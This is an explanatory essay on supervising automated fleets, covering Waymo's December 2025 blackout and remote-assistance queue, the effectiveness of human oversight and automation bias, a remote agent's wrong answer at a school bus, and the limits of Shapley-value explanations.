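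- At about 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it so that other units could get through.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 pm, a Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to another fire. A dispatcher who called the company about it was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

The first of these happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the evening backlog cannot have caused it. SFMTA also admits that it can't tell from its records which effects came from the stranded cars and which came from the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. But the agency believes its staff recorded too few incidents because they were busy dealing with them.

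Calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders also queued. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers who knew which cars were blocking an ambulance therefore could not reach the staff who might have moved them. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response.

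Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, but the two are hard to separate, because the decision about when the software should request help also determined how much work the agents would face in a blackout.

### How a comfortable staffing level fails

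Waymo hasn't published its request rates, so the calculation below uses invented ones. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends a help request once an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it. Then suppose a power cut affects half the fleet, and each of those 1,500 cars sends a request every five minutes.

| | Ordinary hour | Cars in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Time between requests from one car | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
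| Requests per hour | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Agents kept busy | 25 | 150 |
| Cars one agent can serve (fan-out) | 120 | 10 |

Requests bunch together by chance, so an ordinary hour needs more than the 25 agents who would be just enough if requests arrived at regular intervals. According to the standard queueing formula for independent arrivals, more than three quarters of requests would wait with 26 agents. With 35, only about one in 25 would wait, so 70 agents would seem to leave a generous reserve.

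In the blackout, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, while the affected cars would send 300 a minute if they got their answers immediately. The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. Each car then drives for four and a half minutes, waits nearly six minutes for an agent and gets its answer. At any moment, about 870 of the 1,500 cars would be standing still, even if the agents ignored the rest of the fleet.

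Both columns have the same staffing ratio of one agent for 43 cars, but the span of supervision fell from 120 cars to ten. An organisation that sets its staffing by the average load can meet every target for years and still fail on the first day that all its devices need help for the same reason.

The real queue may have behaved worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested that when companies have too many requests, sorting and assigning them poorly could create longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. He also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. If an agent gives the second car in a line permission to go, it still can't move until the first one does. Smith called this speculation, and Waymo has not released the data that would test it.

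### What companies disclose

Estimating how many cars one person can supervise requires knowing how often the cars need help, and the industry does not share that figure. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American companies in February 2026 with questions about their remote staff. All seven (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often these staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

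The senator's office published the replies in a single file. In the first, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency of requests "varies". May Mobility argued that figures from different companies would not be comparable and could mislead. Waymo called its request rate a trade secret and treated its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, even though the same letter gave the number of agents and the size of the fleet.

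May Mobility has a point, since one company may count a cleanliness check as a request and another may not. But a regulator could define the terms, as California did when it set a two-minute threshold for a stoppage. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold the figures from the regulator and the city's emergency planners, who could receive them in confidence.

Some of the details companies released are easy to misread. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. The drop shows that its software has improved at one task, but not whether total requests fell. Waymo wrote that its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to, but that average is a poor guide to the peak rate, which is what mattered in December 2025.

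Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week in November, up from over 400,000 in February, although its driverless freeway trips were on hold, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). The February staffing figures may therefore be out of date.

### Keeping the queue short

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. The company can now tell its cars when a region has lost power. Its product director said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars encountering dark traffic signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

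This remedy can greatly reduce the number of agents needed. In the invented example, if the affected cars asked every 15 minutes instead of every five, they would need 50 agents instead of 150. The rest of the fleet would need another 12 or 13, so the existing 70 would be enough. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests by themselves before an agent answers, which suggests that many of those requests could have been cut.

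The drawback is that cars will sometimes proceed when a person would have told them to wait. How serious this is depends on how often agents' answers differed from what the software would have chosen, and how often the agents were right. Waymo has published neither figure. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how serious the problem is, since Waymo did not say how many involved an agent.

The expected-loss rule for approvals helps here because the harm from delay depends on how many other devices are requesting approval at the same time. A check that holds up one car for ten seconds on a quiet evening may be worthwhile, but the same check could do more harm than good if it makes the car block a junction for six minutes. An organisation could therefore set two thresholds for requesting approval, one for normal conditions and a higher one for a surge, and test both in advance.

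*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot and so raises the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. Waymo's regional marking works similarly, since one person or system establishes that the power is out in an area and hundreds of cars use that information.

A group answer should cover only what the devices have in common. All the cars in a district may face traffic signals that are out, but only one has a pedestrian in front of it. Similarly, if a mobile network fails and 20,000 of the battery company's batteries go offline, the controller should combine the alarms into one about the network and separately list any battery that was overheating when contact was lost. A mistake in a group answer affects every device that receives it, so group answers deserve a more careful check than individual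 ones.

Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, doesn't change the average wait, but it can greatly shorten the wait for urgent requests. If 50 of the 870 stationary cars were blocking ambulances or main roads, the 70 agents could answer all 50 within a minute if they knew which cars they were. That information often comes from outside the company, so triage depends on a working hotline. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a triage system. Some cars also need a person on site, and field teams can run short just as agents can. The staff who called about the delayed ambulance were asking when a field team would arrive.

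Reserve staff are the most obvious remedy and probably the least efficient if used alone. Going from 70 agents to 150 around the clock would cost about $21 million a year at an assumed $30 an hour, and most of the extra people would have nothing to do on most days. On-call staff are cheaper, but they would have to start work quickly, since only 55 minutes passed in San Francisco between the surge and the suspension of service. They would also need to be trained in advance, because Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it.

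Even so, some reserve capacity is necessary, because the other remedies only work for situations that someone has foreseen. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2007 work on fan-out, told Reuters that the US government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that she and Koopman both want additional permit conditions once a fleet exceeds a certain size. A size threshold makes sense, but it should count the devices that one event can affect, because 3,000 cars spread over ten cities are less likely to overwhelm their agents than 1,500 in one city.

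An organisation can also run fewer devices when its staff are busy. Zoox told the senator that it monitors its remote staff's workload and, if needed, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or move work to another centre. At the rates in the example, 70 agents can serve 700 cars during a blackout, so a company with 70 agents that wanted to be sure of coping would keep no more than 700 cars in any area that a single power cut could affect.

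The reduction has to come early. Most of the incidents reported in San Francisco happened between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, probably because cars returning to a depot still had to cross junctions where the traffic signals were out. Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The battery company could set up a similar alert for its alarms. As soon as operators receive more than ten alarms in ten minutes, it could postpone software updates and other work that can wait.

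## Whether a human check catches the machine's errors

A company can require a person to approve every disconnection and still gain no protection against mistaken ones. If the operator clicks "approve" within two seconds because the controller is nearly always right, the same batteries are disconnected as would have been without the check. Oversight is nominal when someone holds the role but doesn't affect the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under either definition, it is impossible to tell from an organisation chart whether a check is effective.

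### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to oversee a system effectively, and that these four together are enough.

Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. The person lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or if nobody acts on their objections. If each battery site in a fleet stores a plan for the next 24 hours, as Kraken's large sites do, halting the central software isn't enough, because the sites keep running their stored plans.

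Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. An operator deciding what to do about a hot battery needs to know whether a second sensor also shows a high temperature, but may not need to know how the diagnostic model works.

Self-control means the person can choose an action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as a sound state of mind. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders.

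Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk, but an operator has a reason to let a doubtful discharge run if their bonus depends on the megawatts delivered or if they must write a report after every override. Boredom can also weaken these intentions. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles from the psychology of work to the four conditions, on the grounds that people with a satisfying job are more likely to want to do it well.

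Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument and deliberately left open how much power or knowledge is sufficient for a given job. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a human check fails, but measuring how often it fails requires counting the failures.

### Counting hits and false rejections

Signal detection theory measures how well people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight, where the signal is an error by the machine. A reviewer who stops a wrong action scores a hit, and one who stops a correct action makes a false rejection. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong actions from correct ones, from response bias, which is how readily they reject anything at all. The usual measure of sensitivity is

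d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct actions equally often has a d′ of zero.

Suppose the battery company's controller proposes 1,000 disconnections, of which 100 are mistaken. The table compares four invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Mistaken disconnections stopped (of 100) | Correct disconnections stopped (of 900) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
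|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Rejects only clear errors | 50 | 9 | 941 |
| Rejects anything doubtful | 80 | 62 | 918 |

The last two reviewers are equally good at telling the cases apart, with a d′ of about 2.33, and differ only in how much doubt they need before they reject. Which one the company should prefer depends on the cost of each mistake. In the earlier fire-risk figures, a mistaken disconnection costs $200, while a faulty battery left on for a month causes about $4,320 in expected fire damage. Compared with the other reviewer, the one who rejects anything doubtful would save $6,000 in mistaken disconnections but add about $229,000 in expected fire damage.

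A company learns little from the number of overrides. In the table, the random reviewer overrides 100 decisions and leaves the company worse off than it would be with no reviewer.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means noticing inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. Full synergy means the person and the system together do better than either alone. Many descriptions of human review seem to imply synergy, although an organisation may only need a competent handover.

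### Why reviewers miss errors

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little changes. She concluded that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

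An operator who supervises a quiet evening discharge is in this position. The problem is smaller for an operator who works through an approval queue, since each request calls for attention, but the rarity of errors still matters. If an operator handles 50 requests a shift and 1% are wrong, a wrong one turns up about every two shifts. If engineers improve the controller until only 0.1% are wrong, one turns up about every 20 shifts, or roughly once a month, so the operator gets less practice in recognising errors.

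Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Psychologists call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A battery operator makes a commission error by approving a disconnection although a second sensor reads normal, and an omission error by overlooking a hot battery because the diagnostic model raised no alarm. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on this bias and on complacency, a decline in how well people monitor automation. They found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in most control rooms.

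Such behaviour is partly rational. When a system has worked well for months, checking it has almost no visible benefit, and the operator has other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey called the habit that can follow "learned carelessness". It also affects people whose job is to be sceptical. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police officers overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct at three times the real rate, although they had no obligation to follow the system.

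The evidence on training is mixed. Green, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, found the military group less susceptible to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. Training in decision-making may explain the difference, but so may the kind of people who enter a military academy. The experiment also showed that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. A company that trains its operators to be suspicious should therefore measure how often they reject correct decisions as well as how often they catch errors.

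Operators also lose track of the state of the system. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In that time they formed predictions and partly made decisions that a screen of current readings does not supply. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks these when they suddenly have to intervene, and must act on minimal information or take time to catch up.

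Automation can make this worse by compensating for a fault in a way that hides it. Suppose the battery company has promised 400 MW, and each of its 100,000 batteries is discharging at 4 kW. If 20,000 of them drop out one by one, the controller can raise the rest to their limit of 5 kW, and the total on the operator's screen stays at 400 MW. The total falls only when the next battery fails, and by then the fleet has no reserve left. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system monitor unusual movements as well as correct them. For the battery company, that means displaying the remaining reserve beside the output.

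Manual skill fades too. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring, the expert can become a novice again. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the process is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Bainbridge added that operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary control. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Device fleets may have lacked operators with such skills from the start, since nobody has ever dispatched 100,000 home batteries by hand.

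### A wrong answer about a school bus

A person can also add an error that the machine had avoided. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

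Waymo had good reason to want help with school buses, because Texas officials said that its cars had illegally passed them at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update, but Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another illegal passing on 25 March. On 12 January, however, the car had already responded correctly, and the agent's answer reversed that.

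All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites this incident as a reason to doubt them. It asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems especially likely. The agent worked in Michigan, and the agents Waymo does not require to hold an American licence work overseas. Waymo puts the average delay to its domestic agents at 150 milliseconds, and the bus stood there long enough for several cars to pass it. A poor camera view or a misread question would fit the known facts at least as well. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

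Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo describes such information as just one additional input, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also an input. On this view, the agent in Michigan was acting more as one of the car's sensors than as a check on it, and the car needed some protection against incorrect information from the agent.

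Probability theory offers one. Suppose the car's own cameras make it 95% likely that this is a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a "No" is

(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%

A 28% chance of driving past children as they board is far too high, so the car should stay where it is and ask again. If a second agent independently answered "No", that chance would fall to about 0.8%. The second answer is independent only if the agent does not see the first answer and has a view good enough to correct it. If the camera image is misleading, both agents may make the same mistake.

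### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green studies government algorithms, such as the scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require an official to keep discretion over the result, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. All of them rely on people being able to correct the system, but they rarely cite evidence that people can.

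His next premise is that people mostly cannot. Having a person rubber-stamp decisions is enough to escape a restriction on solely automated ones. Officials who use their discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the human review isn't meaningful, but the random reviewer in the table would pass that test.

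From this, Green concludes that requiring oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. His clearest example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if the court distrusted the score, it should have kept judges from seeing it.

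Much of this evidence comes from tasks unlike fleet control. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, but a battery operator who rejects a disconnection can send a technician and know within days whether the battery was faulty. Operators can therefore learn from their mistakes, and the company can measure them. This difference weakens Green's evidence on bad overrides more than his evidence on missed errors. Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft, which are much more like fleets than courtrooms are, and she expected operators to miss errors there too.

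The design of the human check also affects how well it works. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, limiting the person's options this way made the joint decisions more accurate. Even in Green's field, one evaluation found that staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

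Green accepts that better design will probably help, but he doubts that it can remove the basic difficulty. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it outperforms people, then ask those people to check it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and it is if the operator has to repeat the controller's calculation. But a reviewer may know a fact that the controller lacks, for instance that a technician has opened the battery's casing. They can also judge whether the result is acceptable, which Bainbridge thought was the only kind of monitoring one could expect. For example, an operator who can't verify 100,000 set points can still see that 3,000 homes have fallen below their promised reserve.

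A check also does not have to catch every error to be worth having. In the software update example, review paid for itself even if it caught only 3% of faulty updates. However, that calculation assumes that review does not affect how many faulty updates engineers produce, and Green's argument is strongest against this assumption. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of faulty updates. If engineers test less because they know a review will follow, and the share of faulty updates rises from 1% to 1.5%, then 1.05% of updates reach homes with a fault, slightly more than the 1% that would have done so with the old testing and no review.

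Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. He does not propose removing people from decisions. A private company could adopt the evidence requirement by counting a human check as a safeguard only after measuring how often reviewers catch the machine's errors and how often they reject its correct decisions. Green's argument against relying on untested checks is convincing, but it does not show that tested ones are useless.

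### Remedies

Practice on manual control has the longest history. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as established that intermittently returning control to the operator helps, and reproduces the benefit in a computer model of human performance. The battery company could let each operator dispatch a few hundred homes by hand for 15 minutes a shift, within fixed limits. That would maintain their feel for how batteries respond, but it would not prepare them for a fleet-wide fault.

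Simulators can prepare operators for rare faults, but only those the trainers already know about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a problem. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of handling faults at work.

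The half-hour limit on vigilance is a reason to rotate operators, but it does not show that rotation works. Operators also need time to understand what the fleet is doing. If that takes 15 to 30 minutes and they rotate after 30, they may spend most of their turn catching up. They should lose less of that knowledge by rotating between tasks on the same fleet, such as watching the evening discharge and then reviewing that day's fault reports, than by moving to an unrelated job.

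There is better experimental support for asking for the person's judgement before showing the machine's. Green cites experiments in which requiring people to make a preliminary decision improved their joint performance with an algorithm. Sterz and colleagues explain that a machine's answer acts as an anchor, drawing attention to the facts that agree with it. But users like such systems less and each decision takes longer, so the method suits a disputed diagnosis better than a surge of urgent requests.

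In a fleet, an operator whose queue contains only batteries flagged for disconnection knows that the controller has classed each one as faulty, even if its diagnosis is hidden. The company could mix in some batteries that the controller has classed as healthy and ask the operator to judge each one. This takes more review time, but it could also reveal faults that the controller missed.

Seeded test faults are deliberate errors that a company places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this by projecting images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised to keep them alert. Her warning matters less if operators know the company plants test cases and learn afterwards which ones they were. Sterz and colleagues add that people who encounter system errors in training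 can become better at spotting them later. The software must block the test commands so that an operator who wrongly approves one does not cut off a real household.

A company can plant test faults to estimate roughly how often an operator catches errors. If an operator catches 15 out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 33% to 67%. The estimate may also be too high, because planting faults makes errors more common and therefore easier to catch. Test faults don't measure how often operators reject correct decisions, so the company also has to follow up on the actions that operators stopped. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same difficulty for regulators in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Regulators must choose between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources. A company with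 a device fleet needs fewer resources for such an experiment because the fleet already produces thousands of similar decisions a month.

Some errors are almost impossible to catch by reviewing cases one at a time. If a batch of sensors reads 10°C too high, each mistaken disconnection looks reasonable, and ten operators who each see three will probably approve all 30. An engineer who compares a month of disconnections with the technicians' findings can see that the mistakes involve sensors with the same part number. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and recommend it alongside real-time review. It comes too late for the first 30 households, but it can lead to a correction that protects others with the same sensor.

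## How an automated decision can be explained

An explanation is an account of why a system made a particular decision. If a controller disconnects a household's battery because of a mistaken diagnosis, the household will want an explanation, and so will the engineer who has to prevent the next mistake. Suppose the controller estimates a 14% chance that a battery will fail within a month and orders a repair because its limit is 10%. The log records that it created a repair order at 6:02 pm, but not why. The 14% score isn't enough of an explanation either, because two batteries can have the same score for different reasons. Publishing the type of model, its training data and the 10% limit would make the system more transparent, but the household still wouldn't know what was unusual about its own battery. An explanation would be that the battery had run hot and had been through many charge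 cycles.

Explanations of individual decisions do not always explain how the whole fleet behaves. If an engineer lowers the risk limit for ordering a battery repair from 10% to 5%, repair orders might rise from 100 a day to 3,000. The explanation for each order will include heat and charge cycles, but not the new limit, which caused the increase. Averaging individual explanations can also hide causes. If temperature adds 8 points to the risk in half of the batteries and subtracts 8 points in the other half, its average contribution is zero, although it affects every battery.

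An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful to what produced the decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from image recognition, where software highlights the parts of a picture that a neural network relied on. The highlighted parts of a husky photograph looked like good evidence for a husky, but the software highlighted essentially the same parts as evidence that the picture showed a flute.

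One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the system's inputs and check whether the explanation correctly predicts what the system does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to language models, but it works for any software that engineers can run again. If heat explains the repair order, the system should not issue the order when it is rerun with a lower temperature reading. An explanation can pass this test even if the decision was wrong, for example because the temperature sensor was broken.

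### Dividing a prediction among its causes

Many explanations of predictive models use feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs, or features. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide what a group of players achieves together. For a feature i in a set N of n features, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

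where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S. In other words, one adds the features in every possible order, notes how much the prediction changes when feature i joins, and takes the average.

Suppose the battery's predicted risk is 2% with neither feature, 8% with temperature alone, 4% with charge cycles alone and 14% with both.

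| Order | Points added by temperature | Points added by charge cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 8 − 2 = 6 | 14 − 8 = 6 |
| Charge cycles first | 14 − 4 = 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

Temperature therefore gets 8 percentage points and charge cycles get 4, which add up to the 12-point difference between 2% and 14%. Of those 12 points, 4 come only from the two factors acting together, and the method splits these equally between them.

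The formula doesn't specify how to calculate the model's output when a feature is treated as unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common methods, which give the same result only when the features are statistically independent. The interventional method fills in the unknown feature with values from other batteries, whether or not those batteries match on the known features. The conditional method uses only batteries that match.

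This choice can change the explanation. Suppose the model reads only sensor A, but sensor B in the same battery always shows the same temperature. The interventional version gives all 12 points to A. The conditional version gives 6 points to each sensor, because knowing either reading reveals the other, even though the model never reads B. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that each version suits a different question. An operator who asks why the model flagged a battery needs the interventional version, while an engineer who wants to learn what makes batteries fail may prefer the conditional one. However, the interventional version mixes values from different batteries, which can create impossible batteries, such as a week-old one with 3,000 charge cycles.

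### Where Shapley values mislead

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents small models in which the only feature that matters gets a score of zero. One of them, restated for batteries with the numbers rescaled, predicts a 15% risk for every battery with new firmware, the software that runs on the device. With old firmware, it predicts 20% for a hot battery and 0% for a cool one. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is 12.5%.

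A hot battery with new firmware has a predicted risk of 15%. Learning the firmware first raises the prediction from 12.5% to 15%. Learning it after the temperature lowers the prediction from 17.5% to 15%. The two changes cancel out, so firmware scores zero. Temperature scores 2.5 points, although cooling this battery would not change its prediction.

A defender of Shapley values can fairly reply that they explain something different, which is how this battery's prediction came to differ from the average. Temperature is informative about that difference until one knows the firmware. Even so, an operator who sees "temperature: +2.5, firmware: 0" will almost certainly conclude that cooling the battery would help.

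Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing v(S) with 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, firmware then scores 1 and temperature 0. On 11 datasets, they compared the resulting feature rankings with those from SHAP, the most widely used tool for Shapley values. The average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison shows how much the ranking depends on the definition, but not which ranking is more useful to an operator.

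In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about methods, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and which treat features separately when the model does. For flexible models such as typical neural networks, these scores alone can be no better than a guess at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction. The proof concerns the worst case, since it requires a method to work for every model of a given class, and the scores may be more reliable for the model a company uses. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found wrong inferences on average in simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

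Using other attribution methods does not resolve the problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley-based explanations creates further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning.

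Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with changed inputs. To find out how temperature affects one battery's risk, an engineer can run the model at every degree from 20 to 60°C, which takes 41 runs. Shapley values are still useful for choosing which of 50 inputs to test this way.

### Counterfactuals and past cases

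A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision, for example, "If the battery had been 5 degrees cooler, the controller would not have ordered a repair." Software finds the change by running the model, so the statement is true of the model even if nobody understands how it works.

A decision often has more than one counterfactual. In the worked case, the 14% risk would fall to 4% without the heat or to 8% without the wear, so either change would bring it below the 10% limit. To choose the smaller change, someone has to decide how many charge cycles count as much as one degree. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person. For example, a household can move its battery into the shade but cannot undo 500 charge cycles.

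A counterfactual also describes the model, not the battery. If heat has already damaged a cell, cooling the battery may cancel the repair order without repairing the cell.

An explanation can also point to similar past cases, such as "of the 50 most similar batteries, seven failed within a month". *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the nearest-neighbours method as the classic example, and compares it to the way doctors and lawyers check a decision against earlier cases. The nearest-neighbours method calculates its prediction from the similar cases, so they are the reason for it. If a neural network makes the prediction and other software looks up similar batteries afterwards, the cases only illustrate the prediction. They may mislead if the lookup software ignores a feature the network relied on, such as the supplier of the cells.

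### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. She points out that people usually explain an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but if the simpler model agrees with the original only 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong.

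Even an imitation of a model that always gives the same answers as the original may reach them for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could be fairly accurate and still give a false account of the original.

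This argument is convincing against imitations, but it does not apply to every explanation of an opaque model. An explanation of one decision can be complete without reproducing the whole model. Rudin accepts this for large rule-based models, in which each explanation can be short. Similarly, a counterfactual is accurate about the one change it describes.

She also argues that understandable models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that many different models may fit the same data about equally well, so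 developers can look for one that is understandable.

The explainable boosting machine is a popular model of this kind. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and can include extra terms for pairs of features. For the battery, it could show a base risk of 2%, plus 6 points for heat, 2 for wear and 4 for the combination. The model adds exactly these numbers to get 14%, and they show the interaction that is hidden in the Shapley values of 8 and 4.

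Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 and the best opaque model scored 0.844. The explainable model took 0.1 seconds to process 88,413 people, while the opaque model took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor.

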